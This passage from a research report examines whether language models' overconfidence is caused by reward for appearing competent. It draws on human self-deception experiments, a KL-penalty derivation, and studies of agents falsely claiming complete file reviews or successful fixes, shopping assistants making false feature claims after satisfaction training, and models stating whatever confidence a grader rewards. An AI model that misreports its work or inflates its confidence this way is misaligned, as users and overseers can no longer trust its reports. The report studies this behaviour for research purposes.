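This seriously challenges motivational explanations of overconfidence on well-defined tasks. But a clear standard would also reduce overconfidence if the motive were real. In *Wishful Thinking*, people can adopt only beliefs that the available evidence doesn't obviously contradict, and a precise question leaves fewer of these. Mayraz's participants were likewise less biased when the charts left less uncertainty. So the six experiments are better evidence of when motivation matters than of whether it exists. In the studies by Mobius and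 colleagues and by Drobner and Goerg, the bias persisted even when the question was precise, but it was only about 5 points.

### Confidence for an audience

Besides feeling good or seeming to promise money, a flattering belief can help to convince other people. This benefit is the closest human counterpart to rewarding a model for looking competent. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. A liar has to keep two versions of events in mind, which is tiring and may slow her down or make her visibly nervous. If she believes her own story, she avoids these problems and may feel less guilty. She doesn't have to know the truth at any level, because she can fail to take in unflattering facts.

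Ewers and Zimmermann (2015) found that participants stated higher confidence when they had an audience to impress, but the study did not measure what participants privately believed. To test for self-deception, a researcher has to offer people a reward for persuading others and then check whether the persuaders' private beliefs change.

To isolate wishful thinking, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) ran an experiment with 288 people in Munich, described in *Deception and Self-Deception*. Participants took a 15-question intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. Half of them then learned that they would meet four "employers" face to face, and that they would earn €15 if one employer, picked at random, ranked them in the top two of their group. The other half, who would later play the employers, did not know about the interviews yet. Before the interviews, everyone estimated their own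 chance of being in the top two. The researchers stressed that nobody else would see these estimates, and more accurate estimates gave a better chance of winning €3.

The average should have been 50%. People who did not know about the interviews averaged 57.8%, and those who did averaged 62.0%. Everyone had taken the same test and had no results yet, so the prospect of having to persuade someone probably caused the extra 4.2 points, about a third of the interviewees' 12 points of overconfidence. The result was only just significant (*p* = 0.049), but Schwardmann and van der Weele found a larger difference when they repeated the experiment with 400 people. Those who knew about the interviews then averaged 60.8%, and those who did not averaged 54.4% (*p* = 0.006).

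So the interviewees had become more confident even in their private, paid estimates. Each then told every employer, in a single sentence, her chance of being in the top two, and most exaggerated by giving a higher figure than their private estimate.

One reason to doubt the private estimates is that the payment for accuracy was a weak incentive. Someone whose estimate was 12 points too high lost only about 2 cents on average, so she might have exaggerated privately to avoid looking like a liar to the researchers, who would see both her private and public figures. To check this, Schwardmann and van der Weele asked for another private estimate after the interviews in the second experiment, this time without paying for accuracy. A quarter of the interviewees repeated their last public claim exactly, which suggests that they cared about consistency. The prospect of an interview did not have a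 significantly larger effect on these people than on the others.

The second experiment also tested other explanations. Participants judged how much private confidence helps in an interview. The prospect of an interview had almost no effect on the self-estimates of participants who thought confidence didn't help, and a larger effect among those who thought it did, although this pattern was only marginally significant. The effect was no larger among people who disliked lying, or among people who thought employers could recognise real ability and who could therefore look forward to the prize if they believed they had done well. Schwardmann and van der Weele use "wishful thinking" to mean only this pleasant anticipation, and conclude that it was not the cause. Their main result is still motivated overconfidence, because people's estimates rose when a high opinion of themselves became more valuable.

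The results don't fit so well with Burks and colleagues' explanation that socially dominant truck drivers overrated themselves because they wanted to impress others. If that were right, the prospect of an interview should raise dominant people's confidence the most. Schwardmann and van der Weele confirmed that assertive people were more confident, but the prospect of an interview seemed to raise their confidence less than other people's. Assertive people may be confident in every situation.

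To test whether confidence persuades, Schwardmann and van der Weele varied it at random. Before the interviews, they showed each participant a coloured ball that indicated with 75% accuracy whether she was in the top two. Among people with the same true result, only luck determined who saw the favourable colour. In the main sessions, each extra point of private confidence that came from this luck raised the employers' estimates by 0.32 points. Bolder claims seemed to explain about half of the effect, and a more convincing manner the rest.

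In other sessions, the employers first had a three-minute lesson in spotting lies, and private confidence no longer seemed to help, but too few interviewees in those sessions had received misleading colours for this result to be reliable. A bigger problem for the theory is that, in the second experiment, interviewees who had known about the interviews from the start did no better than those who found out after giving their estimates. The two groups were almost equally confident by the end of the interviews, so the late group had probably caught up. There is therefore evidence that incentives raise confidence and that confidence persuades, but not that the extra confidence in this experiment won anyone a prize.

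In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke, von Hippel and colleagues (2019) studied how people become more confident when they need to persuade others. They gave 600 online participants a 30-question general-knowledge quiz. Half then wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well before estimating their scores, with payments for the most accurate estimates. The other half estimated their scores before they knew they would have to write an essay.

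The essay writers' estimates were 0.65 questions higher than those of participants who estimated first (*p* = 0.045), although the two groups' actual scores were almost the same. The essay writers also thought they had beaten 73% of the other participants, compared with 70% for those who estimated first. So beliefs shifted in this experiment too, even though participants were paid for accuracy. However, participants as a whole slightly underestimated their scores, so at least part of the increase made the estimates more accurate.

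The timing also makes this weaker evidence of a motive than the interview experiment. People in Munich gave their estimates before they tried to persuade anyone, but here they gave them after writing an essay about how well they did. Writing that essay would remind even an honest person of the questions she found easy.

Some participants could choose ten questions and see whether they had answered them correctly. The essay writers had been right on 80% of the questions they chose, compared with 67% for the people who first had to be accurate. Most of this difference came from the second group, who chose questions on which they had done about 12 points worse than on the whole quiz, presumably to check answers they were unsure of. The essay writers don't appear to have cherry-picked, since their choices were close to representative of their whole quiz.

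The cherry-picking was clearer when Soldà and colleagues repeated this part in a laboratory with 100 students. The essay writers' chosen questions made them look 12 points better than their whole quiz did, while the other group's made them look 4.5 points worse. The essay writers also overestimated their scores by 2.8 questions more than the other group did. But 1.1 of those questions came from the essay writers' lower actual scores, and the remaining 1.7, which was the difference between the two groups' estimates, was not significant. In the online experiment, Soldà and colleagues had expected the essay to have the largest effect on people who could choose their own feedback, but they found no clear evidence of this.

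Selective checking would make it harder to tell whether overconfidence comes from a motive or from missing information. Someone who wants to impress might check only the answers she feels sure of, then forget that she chose them. She can become overconfident this way while judging everything she sees honestly. A representative set of results would correct her estimate, so an estimate that improves with better feedback can still have a motive behind it.

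## What would "motivated" mean for a model trained by reward?

The people in these experiments wanted things such as money, a good opinion of themselves or a favourable ranking from an employer, but a language model may not want anything. Reward only adjusts the model's parameters during training and isn't something the model receives and enjoys. Training is also usually over by the time a user asks the model how well it did. These are reasons to doubt that a model's overconfidence could be motivated at all.

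Alex Turner made a general version of this objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He imagines an AI that learns to put rubbish in a bin because a person presses a reward button each time it does. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action. Those computations were probably about rubbish, so the AI should end up inclined to tidy up rather than to seize the button. Turner adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people don't pursue that goal above all else.

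Against Turner's view, *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites an argument by the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner also says that he has not analysed what changes when training starts from a language model. We don't need to settle this dispute, because even if Turner is right, a judge that gives "I am 95% sure" a higher score will strengthen the computations that produced the phrase. He objects to the idea that models want reward, and reward can raise a model's confidence even if the model doesn't want it.

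### A definition that does not require desire

The definition of motivated overconfidence given earlier requires only that the reward earned by high self-assessments affect the size of the overconfidence when the available information is held fixed.

Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model on the same tasks, tells both which answers were right, and gives only one of them extra reward for stating high confidence. If that copy ends up 20 points overconfident and the other only 5, the extra reward caused 15 of those points and something else caused the other 5. The developer must change only the reward for confidence, because rewards can also carry information. For example, a model that gets more reward for right answers might learn from this which kinds of problem it can solve.

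Other researchers also define motivation by behaviour. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a "functional perspective", which considers what a model does and leaves aside whether it experiences anything. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a motivation as a description that helps predict a model's decisions, and doesn't claim that anything inside the model resembles a motive. But that essay counts only motivations that favour actions expected to lead to some result. This report's definition is weaker, since it would also include a habit that reward has strengthened.

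*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) held the evidence fixed in a similar way, but changed the model's instructions instead of its training. Eight models reviewed documents about ambiguous safety problems at a fictional manufacturer. When the prompt made profit the main objective, they recommended telling the board in 60.5% of cases, down from 74.4%, and rated the same risks as less severe. In a follow-up with four models, a profit objective added 8.3 percentage points to the share of judgments that dismissed the risk, while a safety objective added 0.6.

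According to So, the direction of the objective caused the shift. However, asking for "sound business judgment" had nearly as large an effect as asking for profit, so some of the shift may have come from businesslike language. Models' severity ratings also fell under the profit objective, which So takes as evidence that the objective changed how they perceived the risks. But a model could lower its reported ratings without changing any internal estimate.

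The definition does stretch the ordinary meaning of "motivated". Suppose a company sells bathroom scales that read two kilograms low because customers prefer them. The error depends on what the company earns from low readings, but only the company has a motive. Experimenters who study people can assume that people want money and approval, so a motive is a natural explanation when beliefs change with the stakes. The same result in a model wouldn't show that the model wants anything. It would still help us identify what to fix. Better evidence about the customers' weight would not correct the scales, but changing what the company earns from low readings might.

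Calling a model's overconfidence motivated means claiming that different rewards would have produced a different amount of it. This doesn't imply that the model feels anything, intends to mislead or still pursues reward after training. We can't call a single statement of "90%" motivated without comparing the model's confidence under different rewards. An increase in confidence during training isn't motivated if its causes are unrelated to the reward for expressing it.

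### How a reward for confidence changes reports

Maximising reward with no other constraint tends to make a model repetitive. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, the ideal solution would be to produce only the highest-scoring output. Developers therefore often add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and maximise

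expected reward − β × (divergence of the new model from the starting model)

Here β is the penalty weight, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the theory of wishful thinking also uses to measure the penalty for distorting a belief.

Suppose that the starting model states 60% or 90% confidence equally often, and the judge pays one unit more for 90%, whether or not the answer is right. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models do prefer higher stated confidence on identical answers. If the trained model states 90% with probability *p*, the objective is

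*p* − β[*p* log(*p*/0.5) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/0.5)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 1/β

so the odds of stating 90% are exp(1/β) to 1. With β = 1, the odds are 2.72 to 1, and the model states 90% in 73% of cases. With β = 0.5, they are 7.39 to 1, or 88% of cases.

This is a compromise between earning more reward and staying close to the starting model. With β = 1, the objective is 0.50 if the model keeps stating each figure half the time. If it always states 90%, the objective falls to 0.31 because the penalty outweighs the extra reward. The best mix gives 0.62.

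If the model answers 60% of questions correctly throughout, its overconfidence changes as follows.

| Training | How often it states 90% | Mean confidence | Success rate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | 60% | +15 points |
| β = 1 | 73% | 82% | 60% | +22 points |
| β = 0.5 | 88% | 86% | 60% | +26 points |
| No penalty | 100% | 90% | 60% | +30 points |

The same calculation works for any number of possible outputs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof that the best solution is

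new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to"; the probabilities must still be rescaled to add up to 1. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula applies both to rewards based on human preferences and to rewards for correct answers. If the reward depends only on correctness, stating 60% or 90% confidence after the same answer gets the same reward, so the formula doesn't change the odds of stating one rather than the other.

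Rewarding confidence leaves accuracy unchanged in this example because the starting model states 90% confidence equally often on right and wrong answers. Suppose instead that half of its attempts at a problem are right, and that it states 90% on 70% of the right attempts but only 30% of the wrong ones. With β = 1, rewarding confidence then raises accuracy from 50% to 59% and mean confidence from 75% to 82%, so overconfidence falls from 25 points to 23. The effect of rewarding confidence on overconfidence therefore depends on how well the model's stated confidence already distinguishes right from wrong attempts at the same problem.

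Real training only approximates this ideal solution. The formula also can't make a model do something the starting model never does, because a probability of zero stays zero when multiplied by any factor.

### Where the likeness to wishful thinking ends

The formula for wishful belief also gave 73% and 88%. Burgh and Melo multiply the honest probability of each outcome by exp(stake/δ), while training multiplies the old probability of each output by exp(reward/β). But their 73% was a person's belief that she would succeed, whereas here it is how often a model states a particular number, and the model's internal estimate could be anything.

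This matters because people act on their beliefs. Suppose the wishful thinker can toss a coin for two units or nothing, and the cost of distortion δ is 1. The toss is worth one unit on average, but in Burgh and Melo's model she values it at 1.43, so she would turn down a guaranteed 1.4 units to take it. Reward training, by contrast, might change a model's reports without changing its decisions.

Reward can also bias an agent's expectations about the world. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) discusses methods that choose actions by inferring which course of events would accompany high reward. If this inference can change the agent's assumptions about how the world behaves as well as its actions, the agent plans as if unlikely disasters won't happen and takes too many risks. Holding those assumptions fixed, so that reward affects only the actions, corrects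 the error. The calculation for stated confidence changes only the model's outputs, so it doesn't introduce this error.

The penalty in Caplin and Leahy's theory favours accuracy, while the training penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, which may already be overconfident. In the table above, even an extremely strong training penalty would leave the original 15 points of overconfidence.

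### Three possible results of training

Suppose a judge has rewarded high confidence, and the model now states 90% confidence on tasks where it succeeds 60% of the time. This could happen in at least three ways. In report inflation, the model's internal estimate is lower than the figure it states. In belief distortion, the internal estimate is too high, and the report matches it. The model might instead have learned to state whatever confidence the grader rewards, so that its stated confidence depends on who appears to be grading it.

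| Result of training | Internal estimate | Report to a judge that rewards confidence | Report to a judge that rewards accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report inflation | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Belief distortion | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Policy of pleasing the grader | 60% | 90% | 60% |

These are pure cases, and a real model could combine them.

The distinction assumes that a model has internal estimates, which some researchers would dispute. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) respond to the view that AI has no meaningful beliefs by measuring "effective" beliefs, meaning how a model internally represents the facts. In this report, an internal estimate can be any signal that tracks the model's chance of success and influences what it does.

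Liang and colleagues studied AI shopping assistants before and after training that rewarded user satisfaction. When an assistant had no information about whether the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the feature was present in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When it had information that the feature was missing or unsuitable, it made false claims in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. The researchers estimated the assistant's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

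This looks like report inflation, though about products rather than the model's own performance. But a multiple-choice answer is also an output, and training on conversations may have affected multiple-choice answers less than conversational ones. If so, the measure could miss a change in what the assistant uses to make decisions.

Report inflation should be the easiest of the three to repair because the model already has a better estimate. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes reasoning models whose stated confidence was too high. A linear probe, which predicts whether an answer is right from a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, was much better calibrated. The paper proposes replacing the confidence figures in the model's outputs with the probe's, then training a model on the corrected text. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) also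 attributes poor reports to models failing to express information they have. It cites probes with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance.

A calibrated probe doesn't establish that the model believes what the probe predicts. Researchers fit probes to answers they have already marked right or wrong, so the calibration may come from those labels. The model may also contain useful information without using it, so a probe could be accurate even when the estimate that guides the model's decisions is too high.

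*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined what guides a model's decision to abstain. The model's internal activity predicted both its stated confidence and a calibrated measure of confidence, but distinguished right answers from wrong ones only modestly (AUROC 0.59). The part of this correctness signal that the two confidence measures did not explain did not predict abstention. The model seemed to rely on its confidence rather than on better private knowledge of whether it was right.

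If training has distorted a model's internal confidence, the model will answer questions it should abstain from. A user could correct its confidence reports by subtracting 30 points from each, but this wouldn't improve the model's own decisions. To fix the distortion, developers would have to train the internal estimate to match actual results.

A policy of pleasing the grader is harder to repair because the repair can appear to work when it hasn't. If developers retrain the model with a judge that rewards accuracy, the model may give that judge accurate figures but still inflate them whenever the setting resembles its earlier training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the general point that identical behaviour in training can lead to very different results in deployment, depending on what motivated it. Developers would need to reward accuracy across many kinds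 of apparent grader, and then test whether changing the model's information about the grader changes its confidence.

### How an inflated report could become a belief

Rewarding only the final confidence figure can also change the reasoning that leads to it, because the formula applies to whole outputs. Suppose the starting model checks its answer for mistakes in half of its attempts, and then states 90% confidence 20% of the time. In the other half, it lists reasons why the answer is good, and then states 90% confidence 80% of the time. If stating 90% earns one extra unit of reward and β = 1, the share of attempts with one-sided reasoning rises from 50% to 64%. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) found that training a model to prefer one kind of answer increased reasoning that rationalised that preference.

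A model that checks its work less often will find fewer mistakes, so its internal estimate of its accuracy may rise along with the confidence it reports. Better evidence would reduce this error, but the motive would still have caused it, as with people who check only the answers they feel sure of.

A model also reads its own earlier statements as it works. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) tested how this affects later answers by giving 22 models a conversation in which they had already answered a question such as "Is chess a sport?" The test changed only whether that answer was yes or no, then asked a different question about the same subject. The earlier answer affected the later one, and when a single pattern of internal activity was removed, at most 17% of the effect remained in any model.

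An agent's statement of 90% confidence early in a task might therefore influence its later estimates, but it may not always raise them. Armstrong's questions were not about the models' abilities, and in some models, a "yes" often made another "yes" less likely.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why confidence might grow. If a model settles on an answer and keeps reasoning, each new sentence is more likely to support that answer. The reasoning looks increasingly consistent, so stated confidence rises, while the chance that the answer is right stays the same. This argument assumes the model never changes its answer, so it doesn't apply when further reasoning uncovers a mistake.

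The effect may also outlast a conversation if developers train a model on statements about itself. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set expressed one belief about the self, such as being capable or incapable, but rarely named it. On types of question that the training had not covered, the models then chose replies that matched the belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often.

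The training also affected unrelated tasks. Models trained on the "incapable" reactions answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the "capable" ones, even on factual questions they had previously answered correctly. Training a model on confident reports might similarly make it less willing to abstain. But Wu and colleagues trained their models to imitate written examples, not to earn reward. Their results show that statements about the self can change behaviour, but don't establish that an appearance reward would have the same effect. If it did, report inflation could turn into belief distortion as training continued, and correcting the reports early would be easier than repairing the model's estimates later.

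## How far do current models overstate their own success?

Current models overstate their own success by a large margin, whatever the cause. Since late 2025, researchers have measured this in two ways. Some ask a model to estimate its chance of success and compare the estimate with the results, while others compare an agent's final report with the record of its actions. A lack of information might explain most of the overestimates found by the first method, but the second finds false statements about work the agent has just done, which are harder to explain that way.

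### Predictions before the attempt

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python problems, then had them attempt the problems separately. They switched off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a problem before predicting, and warned in the prompt that wrongly predicting success would have very bad consequences.

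Every model overestimated its success rate. Most could predict better than chance which problems they would solve, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. The Claude family was an exception, as its more capable models were less overconfident and seemed better at predicting which problems they would solve. Even so, most Claude models were worse at this than several Llama and GPT models.

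These models had no record of their past results, so their expectations may simply have been too high. In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, which it could accept or decline. An accepted contract paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one. The model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each task, so accepting everything and declining everything would both earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. After each accepted contract, the model learned whether its code had worked. It was also instructed to treat failures as a sign of overconfidence.

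The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to make much more money. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about 50%, which is the ideal rate. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. The models that improved did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, and they became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do. Every model's average estimate was still above 50% at the ninth contract.

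This is weaker evidence of a motive than it may seem, because eight results are not many. In the earlier example, the model's prior estimate is 80% and has as much weight as ten past tasks. Four successes and four failures would lower that estimate only to (8 + 4)/(10 + 8) = 67%. A model that declines contracts learns even less, because it doesn't find out whether it would have succeeded. An honest model could therefore still be overconfident at the end. It should have changed its estimate more than GPT-4.1 did, but GPT-4.1 may just be bad at using its past results.

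### Do models act on the confidence they state?

Barkan and colleagues also used the contracts to check whether models' decisions matched their stated confidence. For each level of winnings, they looked for a confidence threshold above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. Nearly all decisions were consistent with such a threshold.

They then worked out how much each model seemed to value money. At the threshold *p*, accepting and declining should be equally attractive, so

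*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

where *w* is the model's winnings so far and *u* is how much it values them. Suppose a model that has won nothing yet has a threshold of 70%. If we set *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1, then 0.7 + 0.3 × *u*(−1) = 0, so *u*(−1) is −2.33. The model acts as if losing a dollar were 2.33 times as bad as winning one is good. All the models were averse to risk in this sense. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the models' estimates, and that the models chose badly because those estimates were too high.

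This counts against report inflation, since a model whose internal estimates are lower than its reports should turn down more contracts than the reports would justify. But a risk-averse model would do the same. Suppose a risk-neutral model adds 20 points to its internal estimate when reporting it. It accepts a contract when its internal estimate is above 50%, which means its reported estimate is above 70%. The method would classify it as a risk-averse model whose reports match its internal estimates. A fixed 20-point inflation would also make its risk aversion look constant, and most of the models did show roughly constant risk aversion unless they had lost more than $2.

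Sonnet 3.5's behaviour can be read in the same two ways. Its acceptance rate fell a lot while its stated confidence fell only a little. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to strong risk aversion, but the model's internal estimate may have fallen further than the confidence it reported. The prompt makes it harder to tell which reading is right. It instructed models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, which would raise the threshold for accepting. It also made them write down their confidence immediately before deciding, so they may have based the decision on the written figure.

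### How estimates change during the work

Kaddour and colleagues took their 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems whose fixes average 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success against an actual rate of 35%, but Gemini 3 Pro was more overconfident. After reviewing their finished fixes, Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against an actual 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%. The table gives overconfidence in percentage points at each stage, with small differences due to rounding.

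| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | +35 | +77 | +37 |
| 25% of the way through | +32 | +65 | +31 |
| 50% of the way through | +28 | +58 | +10 |
| 75% of the way through | +12 | +45 | −10 |
| After, standard review | +39 | +55 | +34 |
| After, asked to find bugs | +26 | +40 | +20 |

These tasks are hard, so even an honest model with noisy evidence should overestimate its success somewhat. Noise can't explain Gemini's estimates before the attempt, which averaged 99%. A weighted average of a prior and evidence that points to 22% can reach 99% only if the prior is at least that high and the evidence gets almost no weight. Gemini was giving nearly the same answer whatever the task. Reward may have strengthened this habit, or a model may answer this way when it can't judge its own ability.

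Kaddour and colleagues also counted the most serious errors across all models and methods. Agents put their chance of success at 70% or higher in 62% of the cases where the fix failed, and below 30% in only 11% of the cases where it worked. Actual success rates were 22% to 35%, so if estimates varied randomly around an accurate average, most would be low, including many for fixes that worked, and few failed fixes would get high ones. But the asymmetry they found adds little to the evidence for a motive, because any model whose estimates are high and almost unrelated to the results will show it, even one that always answers "75%".

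Seeing the finished fix did not help the agents tell good work from bad. AUROC was slightly higher before the attempt than after it for all three models (0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini), although no difference was significant on its own. In one case, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the fix depended on a setting whose exact name it didn't know. An agent that saw the finished code found it sensible and gave 82%, but the fix failed. This fits an explanation based on honest error, in which a model overlooks the same mistakes when it reviews code as when it writes it.

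The reviewing agent saw a proposed fix and had no obvious reason to think the fix was its own. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own fixes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also preferred GPT's fixes, by 19 points. Models favoring their own work therefore can't be the general explanation. If training has made these models too positive, the bias seems to apply to finished code in general.

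Confidence fell as the work progressed, by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success was 17%, below its actual success rate. When a new agent saw the finished fix without the record of the work, its average estimate was 61%.

Barkan and colleagues found almost the opposite in their third experiment. Ten models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of software problems, and estimated their chances of success after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on those they failed, so they first got better and then worse at telling the two apart. Reasoning models did no better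 than the rest, which surprised the researchers.

The most likely reason for the difference is who made the estimate. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the agent doing the work assessed itself. Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent read a partial record of the work and told it to look for signs of confusion. An agent's own reasoning may make it more confident in the approach it has chosen, while a separate agent sees only that the task is unfinished. But the two studies also used different tasks and mostly different models. A better test would show the same partial record to the agent that produced it and to a fresh copy of that agent, and ask both the same question.

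Barkan and colleagues told the models in this experiment that the researchers were judging the accuracy of their estimates, not their success at the task. The instruction evidently did not eliminate the overconfidence, much as paying people for accuracy did not reduce their bias in Mayraz's experiment. This doesn't rule out an effect of incentives, because an instruction in a prompt can't undo what months of training have rewarded.

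*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ* (Theron, 2026) tested whether models become less confident when they make a mistake. Four small open models solved maths problems and stated their confidence after each step. At the step containing their first mistake, their average confidence was between 95% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by ten points or more in fewer than 9% of cases for one model and fewer than 2% for the others.

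Yet lowering these models' stated confidence could help them recover from a mistake. Replacing the confidence stated at the mistake with 10% rather than 95% made them 4 to 23 points more likely to reach the right answer. The same change after a correct step could make them abandon sound reasoning. Theron concludes that the models were bad at noticing mistakes but could often repair them once prompted to doubt. This suggests that overconfidence, at least in small models, comes more from missing information than from a motive, although a model trained always to state high confidence would also fail to report a mistake it had noticed.

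### Asking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points by prompting the reviewer to search for bugs before estimating the chance that the fix worked. In one case, a one-line fix that added a missing field failed. A standard reviewer had given it an 85% chance of working, while the bug-finding reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave the field out and gave it 25%.

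Such cases suggest that the reviewers found real problems, but asking them to look for bugs might also lower their confidence in every fix. To separate these effects, Kaddour and colleagues compared how much confidence fell for fixes that worked and for fixes that didn't.

| Model | Fall when the fix worked | Fall when the fix failed | AUROC, standard review | AUROC, asked to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
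| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The new prompt lowered all of GPT's estimates by about the same amount. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more when the fix was bad, which suggests that the search gave them some useful information, but neither difference was statistically significant.

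Platt scaling, a statistical correction that fits a curve relating stated confidence to actual results, reduced GPT's calibration error to 1 point, compared with 30 points for the bug-finding prompt. However, GPT's estimates barely distinguished good fixes from bad ones, so the correction must have moved nearly all of them close to the average success rate of 35%. The corrected estimates are therefore about as unhelpful for choosing between tasks as the earlier agent's estimate of 40% for every task.

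When GPT was asked to find bugs, its estimates fell equally for good and bad fixes. Noisy evidence can't explain this, because the code was the same under both prompts. The bug-finding agents examined the code for longer, averaging 23 steps instead of 13, but useful evidence should have lowered confidence more for the bad fixes. So GPT's stated confidence depends partly on what the user seems to be asking for. We would expect this from a policy of pleasing the grader, but an honest reviewer might also do it if it took a request for bugs as a hint that there were some.

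### Claims to have finished

A model may misjudge its chances of success because it has too little information about its abilities. That is a weaker explanation when it misreports what it did, because it has access to the record. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, which measures how often agents misreport their work. Agents had to review a set of files in one of five scenarios, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fit together in each model's context window, and the prompt asked agents to say how they had scoped the review.

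Smyth and colleagues then checked which files each agent had opened. They leniently counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the report was misleading because it either claimed that the agent had read everything or did not mention the unopened files.

The share of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The table shows five of the twelve models. The last three columns are shares of the incomplete reviews.

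| Model | Incomplete reviews | Falsely claimed to be complete | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.0% | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.0% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82.0% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78.0% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| All twelve models | 67.9% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

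The models behaved very differently, which the combined figure does not show. Grok usually did not mention the files it had skipped, while Claude Opus 5 always either admitted skipping files or made a false claim, and Claude Fable 5 nearly always did. Only false claims count as overclaims here, so 52.8% is the better figure for comparison with other studies.

These false claims can hide serious problems. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but they had warned their users.

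Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Honestly losing track during a long job doesn't explain this well, because it should lead to false claims often when an agent has missed a file or two and rarely when it has read almost nothing. The model seems to report a finished review because that is how reviews usually end, with little regard for the record of what it read. Reward could have taught it to do that, but so could imitating the many reports that people write after doing the work.

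Agents can also delegate work to other agents, and might then unknowingly repeat false reports. Smyth and colleagues tested this in 1,200 further runs, requiring delegation in half and forbidding it in the rest. Delegation led agents to cover more files overall. Among the reviews that remained incomplete, delegation made misleading reports more common in Claude models and did not reduce them in GPT models. Misleading reports were frequent even without delegation, so repeating other agents' mistakes can explain only some of them.

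OverclaimBench can't detect when an agent finishes a review but says it hasn't, so it can't establish that reporting errors favour the agent. Smyth and colleagues also made the file collections larger and more complicated because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming. The rates therefore describe long, tedious reviews and probably overstate how often agents make false claims in everyday use.

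### False success in robot tasks

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counted both false claims of success and false claims of failure. Agents wrote code to control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, such as stacking bowls or hanging a mug on a rack. An agent could end an attempt at any time by declaring success or failure, and a hidden program checked the result. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, succeeding in 55 of 75 attempts. The table shows what it and Claude Opus 5 claimed when they failed. Opus 5 ran in two pieces of agent software.

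| System | Failed attempts | Admitted failure | Falsely claimed success | Made no claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
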